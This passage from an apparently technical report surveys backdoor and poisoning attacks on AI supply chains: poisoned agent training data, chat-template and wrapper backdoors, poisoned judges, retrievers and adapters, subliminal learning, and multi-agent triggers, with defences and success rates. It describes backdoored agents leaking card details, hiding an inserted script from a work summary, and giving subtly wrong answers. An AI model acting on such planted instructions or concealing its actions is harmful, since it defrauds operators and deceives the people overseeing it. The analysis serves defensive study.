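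Boisvert and colleagues conclude that poisoned students do their work as well as clean ones. The shop results fit this conclusion slightly less well, since the poisoned student completed 35.4% of its tasks and the clean one 41.7%. That gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it may be chance. Either way, a customer would probably compare the poisoned student with the untrained model, which completed only 22.6%, and be satisfied.

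The backdoor was easier to notice when its harmful action interfered with the task. In a variant where the triggered agent went to the attacker's website, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Altering an account number is more like the leak, because the rest of the payment goes through as usual.

The researchers made the attack easier in the web experiment by giving the agent a general tool for calling outside servers, which the leak used. Boisvert and colleagues reply that where an operator restricts network access, the attacker could choose another action, such as changing permissions or sending an e-mail. But those actions also need tools. The extractor in the invoice pipeline has no tools, so it can do harm only through the text it writes, and these experiments did not test that kind of harm.

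### Poisoning through the teacher's surroundings

Environment poisoning needs the least access of the three routes. In the web experiment, many copies of a 70-billion-parameter model explored the sites. Another copy described what each explorer seemed to be trying to do, and another kept only the sensible records. The attackers placed an instruction in some of the pages, and 1,242 steps with the harmful action got through both stages into a training set of 54,000. In the shop experiment, the instruction was in a tool's reply.

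The attackers used the same instruction as the trigger when they tested the student, so Boisvert and colleagues checked whether the attack was more than ordinary prompt injection. Before training, the instruction worked on the student 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the web, compared with 100% and 91.7% afterwards. The training thus made an unreliable injection reliable. The attack is still weaker than one with a harmless-looking trigger, because the hostile text has to be present while the agent works, so a filter can look for it.

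Guard models, which are trained to flag unsafe content, gave little protection. Boisvert and colleagues had four of them screen the training data, and none found more than 8% of the traces from the dishonest supplier. The most sensitive one also flagged 52% of the harmless shop traces, apparently because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. With the poisoned environment, one guard caught 69% of the bad steps in the web data with no false alarms, but only 10% in the shop data.

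Boisvert and colleagues argue that even the web data would remain dangerous after this filtering, since more than 370 bad steps would be left. The direct attack began to work at 225 bad steps and almost always worked at 454, so 370 falls between the two thresholds, which also come from an attack with a different trigger. The filter might therefore have weakened the web attack considerably, and only retraining on the filtered data would show whether it did. The argument is stronger for the shop, where the most sensitive guard would have left 158 bad traces and 100 were enough for the direct attack.

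### Whether further training removes the backdoor

A developer who fine-tunes a backdoored base model may not remove the backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors could persist through safety training, and were more likely to do so in larger models. These backdoors were not planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, but this hardly matters for a dishonest developer, who can plant one at any stage.

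Boisvert and colleagues tested the same question on agents. They took heavily poisoned students (50% of the training data for the shop agent and 25% for the web agent) and trained them further on clean data. The shop agent received up to 5,000 examples, including 70 from the airline tasks later used to test it; the rest were general examples of tool use. The web agent received a clean version of the data that had been poisoned. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena, while task success at first improved.

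A technical weakness of the shop result is that the clean training used a learning rate (which sets how far each example moves the weights) ten times smaller than the training that planted the backdoor. But Boisvert and colleagues also fitted a small adapter at the higher rate, on up to 1,000 clean examples, and attack success remained at 100%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, did no better. Three rounds on 200 clean shop tasks raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, but attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task and the trigger never appeared in training, so nothing discouraged the leak. Boisvert and colleagues suggest rewarding or penalising individual steps instead, but have not tried it.

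The experiments also included a detector called Watch the Weights, which compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags any task that activates those directions in an unusual way. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of the harmless tasks on WebArena. The detector learns what is usual from a sample of clean data, and the available samples differed from the agents' real work. An operator with a good sample of its own traffic might get better results.

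### Poisoned documents in pretraining data

An outsider may be able to plant a backdoor in a base model without a supplier's help, because pretraining uses text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models safer because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with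 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in further experiments. In one, a model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German. In another, a model learned through fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

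Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and nobody yet knows whether a backdoor for a harmful action in a particular context would need more documents. More clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They mention earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived such training in models of up to 7 billion weights, though they consider the evidence inconclusive.

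### Adapters and merged models

A malicious developer can supply an adapter instead of a whole model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public collections hold hundreds of thousands of adapters made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the standard method, and that users often install them after only a quick check. Its experiments show that poisoned training data can reliably backdoor these small files too. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a way to backdoor somebody else's adapter without the original training data. An attacker could therefore distribute a tampered copy of a familiar adapter from a respected author.

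An attack called LoRATK combines an adapter that has a useful skill with one that has a backdoor. The two adapters change different parts of the model, so the combined adapter keeps both the skill and the backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the attack and found that adding the backdoor changed accuracy on the useful task by about one percentage point or less. An integrator that measured only this accuracy would have no reason to reject the combined adapter.

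Some developers merge whole models, for example by averaging their weights, to combine their skills. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack designed for this practice. The attacker uploads one malicious model, and a user who merges it with others gets a model that has the backdoor and still performs well on its tasks. The attack also worked with real models from public collections and withstood three defences. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) presents a version without a trigger, in which models that seem safe individually lose their safety training when merged. Testing the merged model could reveal this fault, which tests of the individual models would miss.

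### Retrievers

A retriever writes no text, so a fault in it can affect the pipeline's output only through what other modules read. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) measured how much a malicious retriever could affect the output this way. They attacked a search agent, a model that searches, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. The attacker supplied only the retriever. The agent, its prompts and the document collection had not been tampered with.

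They scored the final answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The backdoored retrievers raised or lowered F1 by less than two points without the trigger, but F1 was 19 to 31 points lower with it. The losses were largest on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need evidence from several documents. With one retriever, F1 on that set was 54.0 without the trigger and 25.6 with it.

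A second backdoor made the retriever return one chosen document in every round of at least 99.8% of the searches, even though the agent kept rewording its queries. A third made the agent keep searching. In its strongest form, it increased the number of search rounds by 78% to 88% and the time to an answer by 80% to 126%, and the answers were worse. The extra rounds would also raise costs for an operator that pays for each model call.

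After five passes of fine-tuning on clean data, HotpotQA scores still differed by about 30 points between questions with and without the trigger. Xu and colleagues also found that a developer can process the retriever to make several standard detectors less effective while the attack still works.

The furniture maker's retriever could return an outdated contract with higher prices. The checker would then compare an inflated invoice with that contract and approve it. This would benefit a dishonest vendor, who would have to be colluding with the search company.

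One obstacle for the attacker is that straightforward fine-tuning of a retriever often damages its performance on ordinary searches, as *DisarmRAG* (2025) notes. However, the small losses that Xu and colleagues measured suggest that a careful attacker can avoid most of this damage. *DisarmRAG* also points out that safe file formats for models protect users against code hidden in the file, but not against harmful behaviour in the weights.

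A malicious module can also leak documents supplied by an uncompromised retriever. In *RAGLeak* (2026), the attacker trains the model that writes the answers to respond normally unless a question contains the trigger, in which case it encodes the retrieved documents in its answer. The retriever needs only its usual read access. The attacker presumably has to be able to ask questions and read the answers, so the attack seems more dangerous for a public chatbot than for a system used only within an accounts department.

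### Judges and guards

Many operators use one model to check another, as the furniture maker does. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in judges, which are models that score other models' answers. A later review, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), calls *BadJudge* the first formal study of this problem.

In the main experiment, the attacker controlled both the judge and one of the models under evaluation. That model put the trigger into all its answers, and the judge had learned to give such answers full marks. When the attacker could choose which of the judge's training examples to poison and set their scores, poisoning 10% of the examples raised the model's average score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. Poisoning 1% raised it from 1.4 to 4.6.

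An attacker who could only publish text on the web, with no control over the scores, did much worse. One kind of trigger raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3, and the other two did not raise it. The judge was mediocre even before the poisoning, agreeing with a reference model on only 42.5% of the scores.

Tong and colleagues tried the same attack on two other kinds of checking module. A poisoned guard model let through 83% of unsafe prompts, up from 45% before the poisoning, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 93%. A poisoned reranker, which puts retrieved documents in order of relevance, placed the attacker's passage first for 97% of 6,980 queries, compared with fewer than 1% for a clean reranker.

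The closest parallel to the invoice checker is in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), which used language models to classify security alerts as malicious or harmless. The planted rule was to treat every alert about one user as harmless, much as a checker might approve every invoice from one vendor. Two poisoned models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, classified all the malicious alerts about that user as harmless.

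The clean version of Llama-3.1 wrongly let through 20% of the alerts, and the clean Qwen3 let through 71%, so the poison caused most of Llama-3.1's errors but not most of Qwen3's. The poison also lowered Llama-3.1's general accuracy from 96% to 82.7%. A customer who had a clean version to compare would surely notice that drop, but few customers have one.

Further training helped the judge more than it helped the agents and retrievers. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the share of triggered answers that received full marks from 93.8% to 6.3%, but also reduced agreement with the reference model from 45% to 35%. Averaging the judge's weights with those of another judge worked better, reducing the share to zero and raising agreement to 53.8%. It is unclear why clean data worked here and not in the other studies, since the models, tasks and amounts of poison all differed.

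Tong and colleagues recommend merging as a defence, whereas Yuan and colleagues built a backdoor that spreads through it. The results are compatible because averaging diluted the ordinary backdoor in Tong and colleagues' judge, while Yuan and colleagues designed theirs with that dilution in mind. Merging therefore seems useful against careless attackers and old backdoors, but much less useful against a developer who expects it.

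### Subliminal learning

The poisoned traces in *Malice in Agentland* contained the harmful action, so a good enough filter could in principle have found them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a teacher model influences a student model through data that contains no sign of the influence.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure for subliminal learning. Researchers use a system prompt to give a base model, the teacher, some trait, such as a love of cats. They ask it for something unrelated, typically sequences of numbers, and remove any answer that visibly refers to the trait. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is. The student often names cats much more than it did before fine-tuning,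 although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

An extractor's developer might sell synthetic training data as well as models, or a consultancy might train a cheaper extractor on the outputs of an expensive one. In either case, a preference in the supplier's model could pass into the new model even if somebody read every line of the data. It would remain there after the furniture maker ended its contract with the supplier.

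The original experiments suggested that traits pass from teacher to student only when both come from the same base model, since Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass them between different models. This condition may be less strict in practice. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work by Blank and colleagues, who passed a trait between models with different architectures by using ordinary text instead of numbers. An operator that avoids training a model on outputs from models with the same base has probably reduced the risk, but not eliminated it.

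Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to the LoRA method of fine-tuning, which would mean other methods avoid it. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so those results cannot show whether the effect depends on LoRA. An independent replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), confirmed the main finding, but the strength of the effect varied with the trait, task and model, and one model, Ministral, did not show it.

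Testing a student only for the supplier's known preferences may also miss some changes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can shift towards other traits related to the teacher's.

The traits in these experiments are mostly simple preferences for animals, actors or politicians. A preference for one vendor's offers would be similar. A backdoor that changes account numbers under a particular condition is a much more specific behaviour, and these experiments do not show that number sequences could transmit such a backdoor.

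### From a module's failure to the operator's loss

An attack success rate of 99.7% is the probability of the planted behaviour given that the trigger is present. For an operator, the chance of a loss on a particular invoice is roughly

P(trigger appears) × P(behaviour, given the trigger) × P(nothing downstream stops it)

and most of these experiments measure only the middle factor. The researchers choose the trigger and insert it themselves, so the first factor is 1 by design. Its value in practice depends on the kind of trigger. The agents in *Malice in Agentland* leak data only if the attacker can get text onto a page or into a tool's reply. The poisoned alert sorter needs no such help, because its trigger is a user whose alerts arrive in the normal course of business. Xu and colleagues tested this for retrievers with 90 unaltered questions in which the trigger happened to occur. F1 was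 14 to 35 points lower than with the original retrievers, so a badly chosen trigger would also hurt customers whom the attacker had no interest in, and some of them might complain.

The size of the models also limits the conclusions. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned agents with up to 32 billion weights, and Souly and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion. Leading commercial models are probably much larger. Neither group found that size protects a model from poisoning, but outsiders cannot repeat the pretraining experiment at commercial scale. The results apply more directly to small specialised modules such as the extractor, which are also the ones a company is most likely to buy from a firm it knows little about.

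Few of the studies measure the last factor. Xu and colleagues followed the fault from the retriever to the final answer, and Boisvert and colleagues ran their agents with guard models that could stop a task. With these guards in place, the attack success rate in the poisoned-environment experiment stayed at 100% in the shop and was 85% or 93% on the web, depending on the guard. A short program that let the agent contact only addresses on a fixed list would have blocked the leak without having to judge whether an action was harmful, as the guard models did, provided the attacker's address was not on the list.

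## Experiments with a malicious integrator

The consultancy that assembled the invoice pipeline wrote the prompts, wrappers and routing rules but trained none of the models. It may also have repackaged the extractor's model to run on cheaper hardware. Without changing any weights, a dishonest consultancy can add text to a model's input or edit its output before the next module receives it. Both attacks take far less skill than poisoning a model, and a scanner that looks for backdoors in the weights will not find them.

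### The chat template

The chat template is a small program that arranges everything a model receives into a single input. It takes a conversation, labeled by speaker, and writes it in the format the model saw during training. The inference engine, the software that loads and runs the model, executes the template on every request. Most template authors use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, because a template may also have to handle tools or images. These features also let a template treat different conversations differently.

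*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines templates in GGUF, a file format that stores a compressed model and its template together. Large laboratories usually publish only the full-size weights, and other people make the compressed copies that many users run. In April 2026, the public model collection Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. Anyone who republishes a model as a GGUF file can edit its template with ordinary tools.

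The attack adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may be hundreds of lines long. When the trigger appears in the latest user message, the template puts the attacker's instructions at the start of the model's input, before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produces exactly the same text as the original template. Because the model is also unchanged, this backdoor, unlike many backdoors in the weights, does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

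In the invoice pipeline, the trigger could be the timber vendor's name. The extractor would then receive a hidden instruction about the account number whenever that vendor sent an invoice, and nobody would have to tamper with the invoice.

### Eighteen models with and without the trigger

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 short factual questions with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to make subtle errors.

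| Model | Accuracy with the original template, no trigger | Accuracy with the altered template and the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

When only the trigger or only the altered template was present, the average model stayed within two points of its normal accuracy. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. In one, Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when he actually wanted him to become a priest.

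Larger models usually followed the hidden instruction more faithfully than smaller ones in the same family. Fogel and colleagues suspect that models that follow instructions well are easier to exploit this way, though they say their results show only a correlation. If they are right, replacing the extractor's model with a more capable one makes this attack more likely to work.

A second hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models never did so without the trigger. With the trigger, they included the address as a visible link in 90% of answers on average, and in two less noticeable forms in 81% and 67% of answers. The smallest Llama model included the visible link in only 39% of answers.

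Most of these tests ran on one inference engine, llama.cpp. For three of the models, the researchers repeated them on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and accuracy with the trigger stayed below 10% on all four engines. They conclude that the choice of engine gives no protection, because the template is applied before the engine runs the model. This seems right as long as the engine uses the template in the downloaded file. But llama.cpp can also load a template from a separate file, so an operator could use the original developer's template instead.

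### Agents with a poisoned template

An altered template can do more harm in an agent, which acts on what the model writes, than in a system where a person reads the answer first. Fogel and colleagues tested two agents using models with altered templates. One was a browser agent that bought goods from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the checkout, it sent the customer's (fictitious) card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout. The other was a coding agent. When the developer made a certain routine request, it added an attacker's script to a web application and did not mention the script in its summary of the work.

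These demonstrations involved a handful of runs, but the researchers also used two larger benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents do office tasks, including banking, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. In Agent Security Bench, each agent has one tool that belongs to the attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses it.

| Model | AgentDojo, all tasks, with trigger | AgentDojo, banking, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template but no trigger |
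|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 78.6% | 83.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 76.0% | 33.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 33.9% | 15.8% | 7.0% |

On AgentDojo, no model did what the attacker wanted in more than 0.8% of runs without the trigger. The paper concludes that template backdoors reliably hijack agents, which fits the results for Mistral-8B much better than those for Qwen3-8B. In 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model reasoned about the user's task and never took up the planted instruction. The researchers attribute this to the way Qwen3 reasons rather than to any resistance, and they expect that a more explicit instruction, like the one the other two models received, would have worked better. The table therefore does not show that Qwen3-8B is the safer choice.

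In another 15% of Qwen3-8B's failures, the model tried to carry out the attacker's instruction but got the account number wrong. AgentDojo counts these as failed attacks, but a company whose agent did this would still have sent a payment to the wrong account, or at least tried to.

Defences against prompt injection hardly helped. AgentDojo's defence puts markers around outside data, and it had no measurable effect because the planted text was in the system message. On Agent Security Bench, one defence cut the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. All of these defences change the prompt. The experiments did not test a rule outside the model, such as a list of permitted payees.

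### What the model collection's scanners look for

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for malware, unsafe code and known flaws in file formats. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, recorded a completed scan of one of them, which raised no warnings, and then removed the files. A single scan is weak evidence for a detection rate, but none of the scanners is designed to evaluate the instructions a template passes to a model.

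Restricting what code a template may run does not help either. In 2024 a security researcher reported a flaw that let a malicious template run arbitrary programs on the user's computer, and developers fixed it by confining templates to harmless operations. The new attack uses only those operations. In June 2025 the researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a company that makes software for running models locally. Hugging Face decided that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

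Users could do some of this, since a template is readable text. The researchers published a tool that compares the template in a download with the original developer's version and shows every added line. They doubt that the method would work at scale, because many companies change templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. That objection is weaker for the furniture maker, which has only a few models and could have someone read ten added lines. Even Hugging Face may have less to read than its number of files suggests, because its 180,000 GGUF repositories contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, and reviewing each one once would cover all the copies. An automatic scanner could look for the typical structure of a template backdoor, but Fogel and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could disguise it.

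### A wrapper and its settings file

An integrator can also change the model's answer after the model has finished. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested this in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, using a wrapper and a separate settings file, which they call metadata. When their attack was active, the wrapper added a harmless, clearly visible banner to the answer. They compared four conditions.

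| Condition | Result | What a reviewer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Clean wrapper and clean metadata | Normal answer | Nothing to find |
| Condition in the metadata only | Banner | The condition, in plain text in the metadata |
| Marker in the wrapper only | Banner | The marker, in the wrapper |
| Both files altered, so that two conditions must both hold | Banner only when both hold | No readable condition in the metadata, and no full explanation in either file |

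The experiments covered 15 deployments: six open text models, five open models that also accept images, and four commercial models accessed through an online service. The table gives the lowest and highest success rate in each group when both files were altered. PromptShield is a filter for suspicious text. Partial signing verifies the model's files but not the wrapper or the metadata.

| Deployments | Banner visible, no defence | With PromptShield | With partial signing |
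|---|---|---|---|
| Six open text models, from Llama, Mistral and Qwen | 90–100% | 68–72% | 75–79% |
| Five open vision-language models, from Qwen, LLaVA and BLIP | 90–100% | 66–71% | 73–79% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91–94% | 73–76% | 79–82% |

The choice of model matters little here because the gate is ordinary code that runs after the model has answered, and it made the correct decision every time. Arif and colleagues attribute the rates below 100% to the way different tasks format and filter their output. But this does not explain the last column very well. Partial signing does not cover the two altered files, so it should have had no effect on the banner, yet the success rate fell by 12 to 24 points. Until someone explains this drop, the figures for the other defences also deserve some caution.

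The models' underlying answers changed little. Accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive, for example, fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. The researchers also uploaded a working demonstration to Hugging Face and GitHub, and neither site issued an automatic security warning.

Arif and colleagues propose a defence called TIF-BAH (Template Integrity Filter with Behavioral Attestation Header). The filter hashes the wrapper at runtime, ignoring spacing and comments, and compares the result with the hash of a trusted copy. If the hashes differ, the system falls back to a neutral version of the wrapper. The header adds a log entry to each request recording which wrapper ran and whether the gate opened. In their test, TIF-BAH stopped the altered wrapper and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They put the added delay at under 0.5%, but this figure comes from their timing of the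 gate, which computes a similar hash.

Like any check based on hashes or signatures, TIF-BAH does not protect against the party that wrote the trusted copy. It would help the furniture maker against somebody who alters the wrapper after the company approved it, but not against a dishonest consultancy. The filter's hash, as defined in the paper, also leaves out the metadata, so a change confined to the metadata file would pass.

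### Whether the attacker already has control

One objection to this experiment is that anyone who runs an attacker's wrapper has already given the attacker control. The wrapper handles every question and answer, so it can replace either one without a hidden gate. Arif and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot run arbitrary code. That assumption is reasonable for a template that the engine confines to a few operations, but much less reasonable for the demonstration apps and utility packages that they expect developers to copy.

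The gate also needs a secret value that someone supplies when the program runs, and neither file contains it. A stranger who publishes a wrapper online has no obvious way to put that secret on the computers of people who copy the wrapper. A consultancy that also manages the furniture maker's settings could, but that access would give it simpler ways to alter the answers.

The objection mostly succeeds, because the experiment does not give an attacker any power that a malicious wrapper lacks. It does show that the attacker can hide the condition from a reviewer who checks one file at a time. That could matter to a consultancy whose client reads its code, although a careful reader of the wrapper would see that it sometimes changes the answer. Arif and colleagues say that conditional code of this kind is not unique to AI. In their view, the AI-specific risk is that people check the weights but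 neglect the text files around them, and then mistake the output for the model's own behaviour.

The objection is weaker against the chat-template attack, because someone who downloads a model may not know that the download includes a program. The program can only write text, which would make it fairly harmless in most software, but here a model reads the text as instructions from its operator and acts on them with its own tools. In the browser experiment, the template had no network access, but the agent did and used it to send the card details.

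Language models also spare the attacker much of the programming. The hidden instruction in the template experiment was short and in ordinary English, and the models used it to produce a suitable error for each of several hundred questions. In another test, Arif and colleagues instead had the wrapper's code reorder recommendations or cited sources. This worked in only 17% of cases for recommendations and 0.5% for sources, because most of the answers contained no list that the code could rearrange.

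### Customised assistants with hidden instructions

Some integrators write only a system prompt. OpenAI and other companies let customers build an assistant by describing in plain language what it should do, and then share it with others. Users normally cannot read these instructions. By early 2024, OpenAI's customers had built more than 3 million of these assistants, called GPTs. At that time, *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined what a dishonest builder could do with one.

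In Zhang and colleagues' study, the builder could only write instructions and had no access to the model's weights. The assistants sorted short texts into categories, and the builder hid an instruction to give a certain label whenever a trigger was present. The trigger was a word, a type of sentence structure, or a topic. A topic trigger requires no tampering with the input, so it is the closest of the three to an instruction about one vendor's invoices.

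The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 400 spam and legitimate text messages. When the messages contained a trigger word, all six models gave the attacker's label every time. Accuracy on messages without the trigger fell by no more than 3.3 points for five of the models. For Claude 3 it fell from 94.3% to 86.8% or 83.5%, depending on which label the attacker wanted, so the claim that the attack does not compromise the assistant's usefulness is too general. The researchers also tried two defences, one that examines the intent of each sentence and one that tries to neutralise the custom instructions, and report that both made the attack less effective.

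These early instructions stated the planted rule openly, and a current model can detect that. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, asked GPT-5.4 whether the instructions contained a backdoor. Over five repetitions, it flagged all of the 2024 instructions and no clean ones. But it missed 20% of the instructions from two other attacks, which target step-by-step reasoning.

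Chen and colleagues also asked the finished assistants whether they had a backdoor. The assistants again identified all of the 2024 attacks but missed 40% of cases from the other two. The assistants were supposed to judge only from their outward behaviour, but their input included the hidden instructions, so a customer testing an assistant from outside would have less information. In the worst result, the same kinds of check missed every case of backdoored instructions produced by a new automated method.

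Inspection by a model therefore helps against careless builders but gives weak assurance against a builder who prepares for it. The furniture maker can at least use its contract with the consultancy to demand the text of every system prompt, while someone who uses a stranger's assistant through a public store usually has no right to see it.

### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI said in a statement on the social network X that someone had modified the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without authorisation early on 14 May 2025. Grok answers questions on X and has a very large audience. The change directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but the person responsible had circumvented it.

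xAI both trains Grok's model and writes the prompt, so this was not an attack by an outside supplier. The statement did not name anyone, but one of the promised remedies was a check to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. For an operator that buys such a service, it makes little difference whether the supplier's management or one of its staff made the change.

The change was also much cruder than the ones in the experiments. Grok brought up the topic in replies to unrelated posts, and users noticed within hours. An instruction that applied only to one vendor's invoices would have been much harder to notice.

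xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publication lets outsiders read the prompt and comment on changes, but they still have to trust xAI that the published text is the one Grok receives.

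## Experiments on behaviour that arises only between modules

In the invoice pipeline, the planner sends every invoice to the same extractor. In larger systems, the planner makes more decisions. A travel company's assistant, for example, might split a customer's request into a flight search, a hotel search and a question about the customer's account, then choose an agent for each part from a pool supplied by several companies. If one of these agents has a planted instruction, the planner's choices affect whether that agent receives the text that triggers the instruction.

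In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) study behaviour that arises only between modules. They also hid a condition in a wrapper and its settings file.

### A trigger that has to reach the right agent

In one experiment, a client agent divides the user's request into segments and sends each one to a remote agent. The attacker adds text to the prompt template of exactly one remote agent, writes the user's request, and puts a trigger in one segment. The attacker does not change the weights, the client agent or the router. The planted behaviour should appear only if the segment with the trigger reaches the compromised agent, so this is a case of conjunctive activation.

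The router in the experiments is a formula. It gives the probability that a segment reaches the compromised agent as

P(reach) = αA + ρAK

where A is 1 if the segment concerns the user's account and 0 if it doesn't, and K is 1 if the segment contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The number α is the router's ordinary tendency to send account questions to this agent. The number ρ, the routing bias, is the extra probability that the trigger adds. A total above 1 counts as 1, and the other agents share the remaining probability equally. The attack then succeeds with probability

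P(success) = P(reach) × P(template takes effect, given that the segment arrived)

Suppose there are five remote agents, α is 0.3, ρ is 0.5, and the planted text takes effect with probability 0.75. If the attacker puts the trigger in the account question, that segment reaches the compromised agent with probability 0.8 and each of the four clean agents with probability 0.05. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Without the routing bias, that probability would be 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. If the trigger were in the flight search, the attack would never succeed, because A would be 0.

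An attacker can replace some of this planning by repeating the attack, since ten independent requests, each with a 22.5% chance of success, give a 92% chance of at least one success. Repetition works best against a public assistant, where the dishonest supplier of one agent can also pose as a customer. In the invoice pipeline, the first factor is 1 because the extractor receives every invoice. The attack there is an ordinary prompt backdoor, much like those that dishonest builders can put in customised assistants.

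### Results for stars, chains and branching networks

Arif and colleagues tested three layouts. In a star, the client sends each segment straight to a remote agent. In a chain, the agents work one after another. In a directed acyclic graph (DAG), the paths can branch and merge but never loop back. They ran each configuration 50 times, drawing agents from a pool of 20 role descriptions.

The researchers compared attacks with and without optimisation. Partial optimisation covered the routing bias and the choice of segment for the trigger. Full optimisation also covered the position of the planted text in the template. In the table below, arrows show the change from no optimisation to partial optimisation.

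| Model | Star | Chain | DAG | Mean, no optimisation | Mean, partial | Mean, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 20% → 60% | 10% → 30% | 40% → 40% | 23% | 43% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% → 40% | 40% → 100% | 10% → 80% | 30% | 73% | 60% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 20% → 60% | 40% → 60% | 40% → 80% | 33% | 67% | 65% |

Full optimisation roughly doubled the mean success rate, and the attack then succeeded every time in each model's best layout. Partial optimisation had a higher mean than full optimisation with Mistral-7B and about the same mean with LLaMA3-8B, although Arif and colleagues write that full optimisation gave the highest means for all three models. Choosing the position of the planted text therefore seems to have helped only the smallest model.

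No layout was consistently safer than the others. In the paper's table, unoptimised attacks succeed on average 27% of the time in stars and 30% in both chains and DAGs. This conflicts with the appendix, which describes stars as highly vulnerable even without optimisation, and chains and DAGs as more resistant. In a further test that averaged over three values of the routing bias, the attack succeeded in 50% of runs in stars, 52% in chains and 57% in DAGs.

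The attack also worked on two newer models. As the routing bias rose from 0 to 0.8, the success rate rose from 19% to 69% for Llama-4-Scout and from 22% to 73% for GPT-5-mini.

### False activations and the routing bias

In the main experiment by Arif and colleagues, the planted instruction sometimes took effect without its trigger. After full optimisation, the template alone produced the planted behaviour in 40% of runs with Gemma-2B, 50% with Mistral-7B and 20% with LLaMA3-8B in at least one layout. An operator who tried such an agent on a few ordinary requests would probably see something wrong. Arif and colleagues say that false activations stayed near zero, which does not match these results but does match their tests on the two newer models, where the template alone produced the behaviour in only 2% to 4% of runs.

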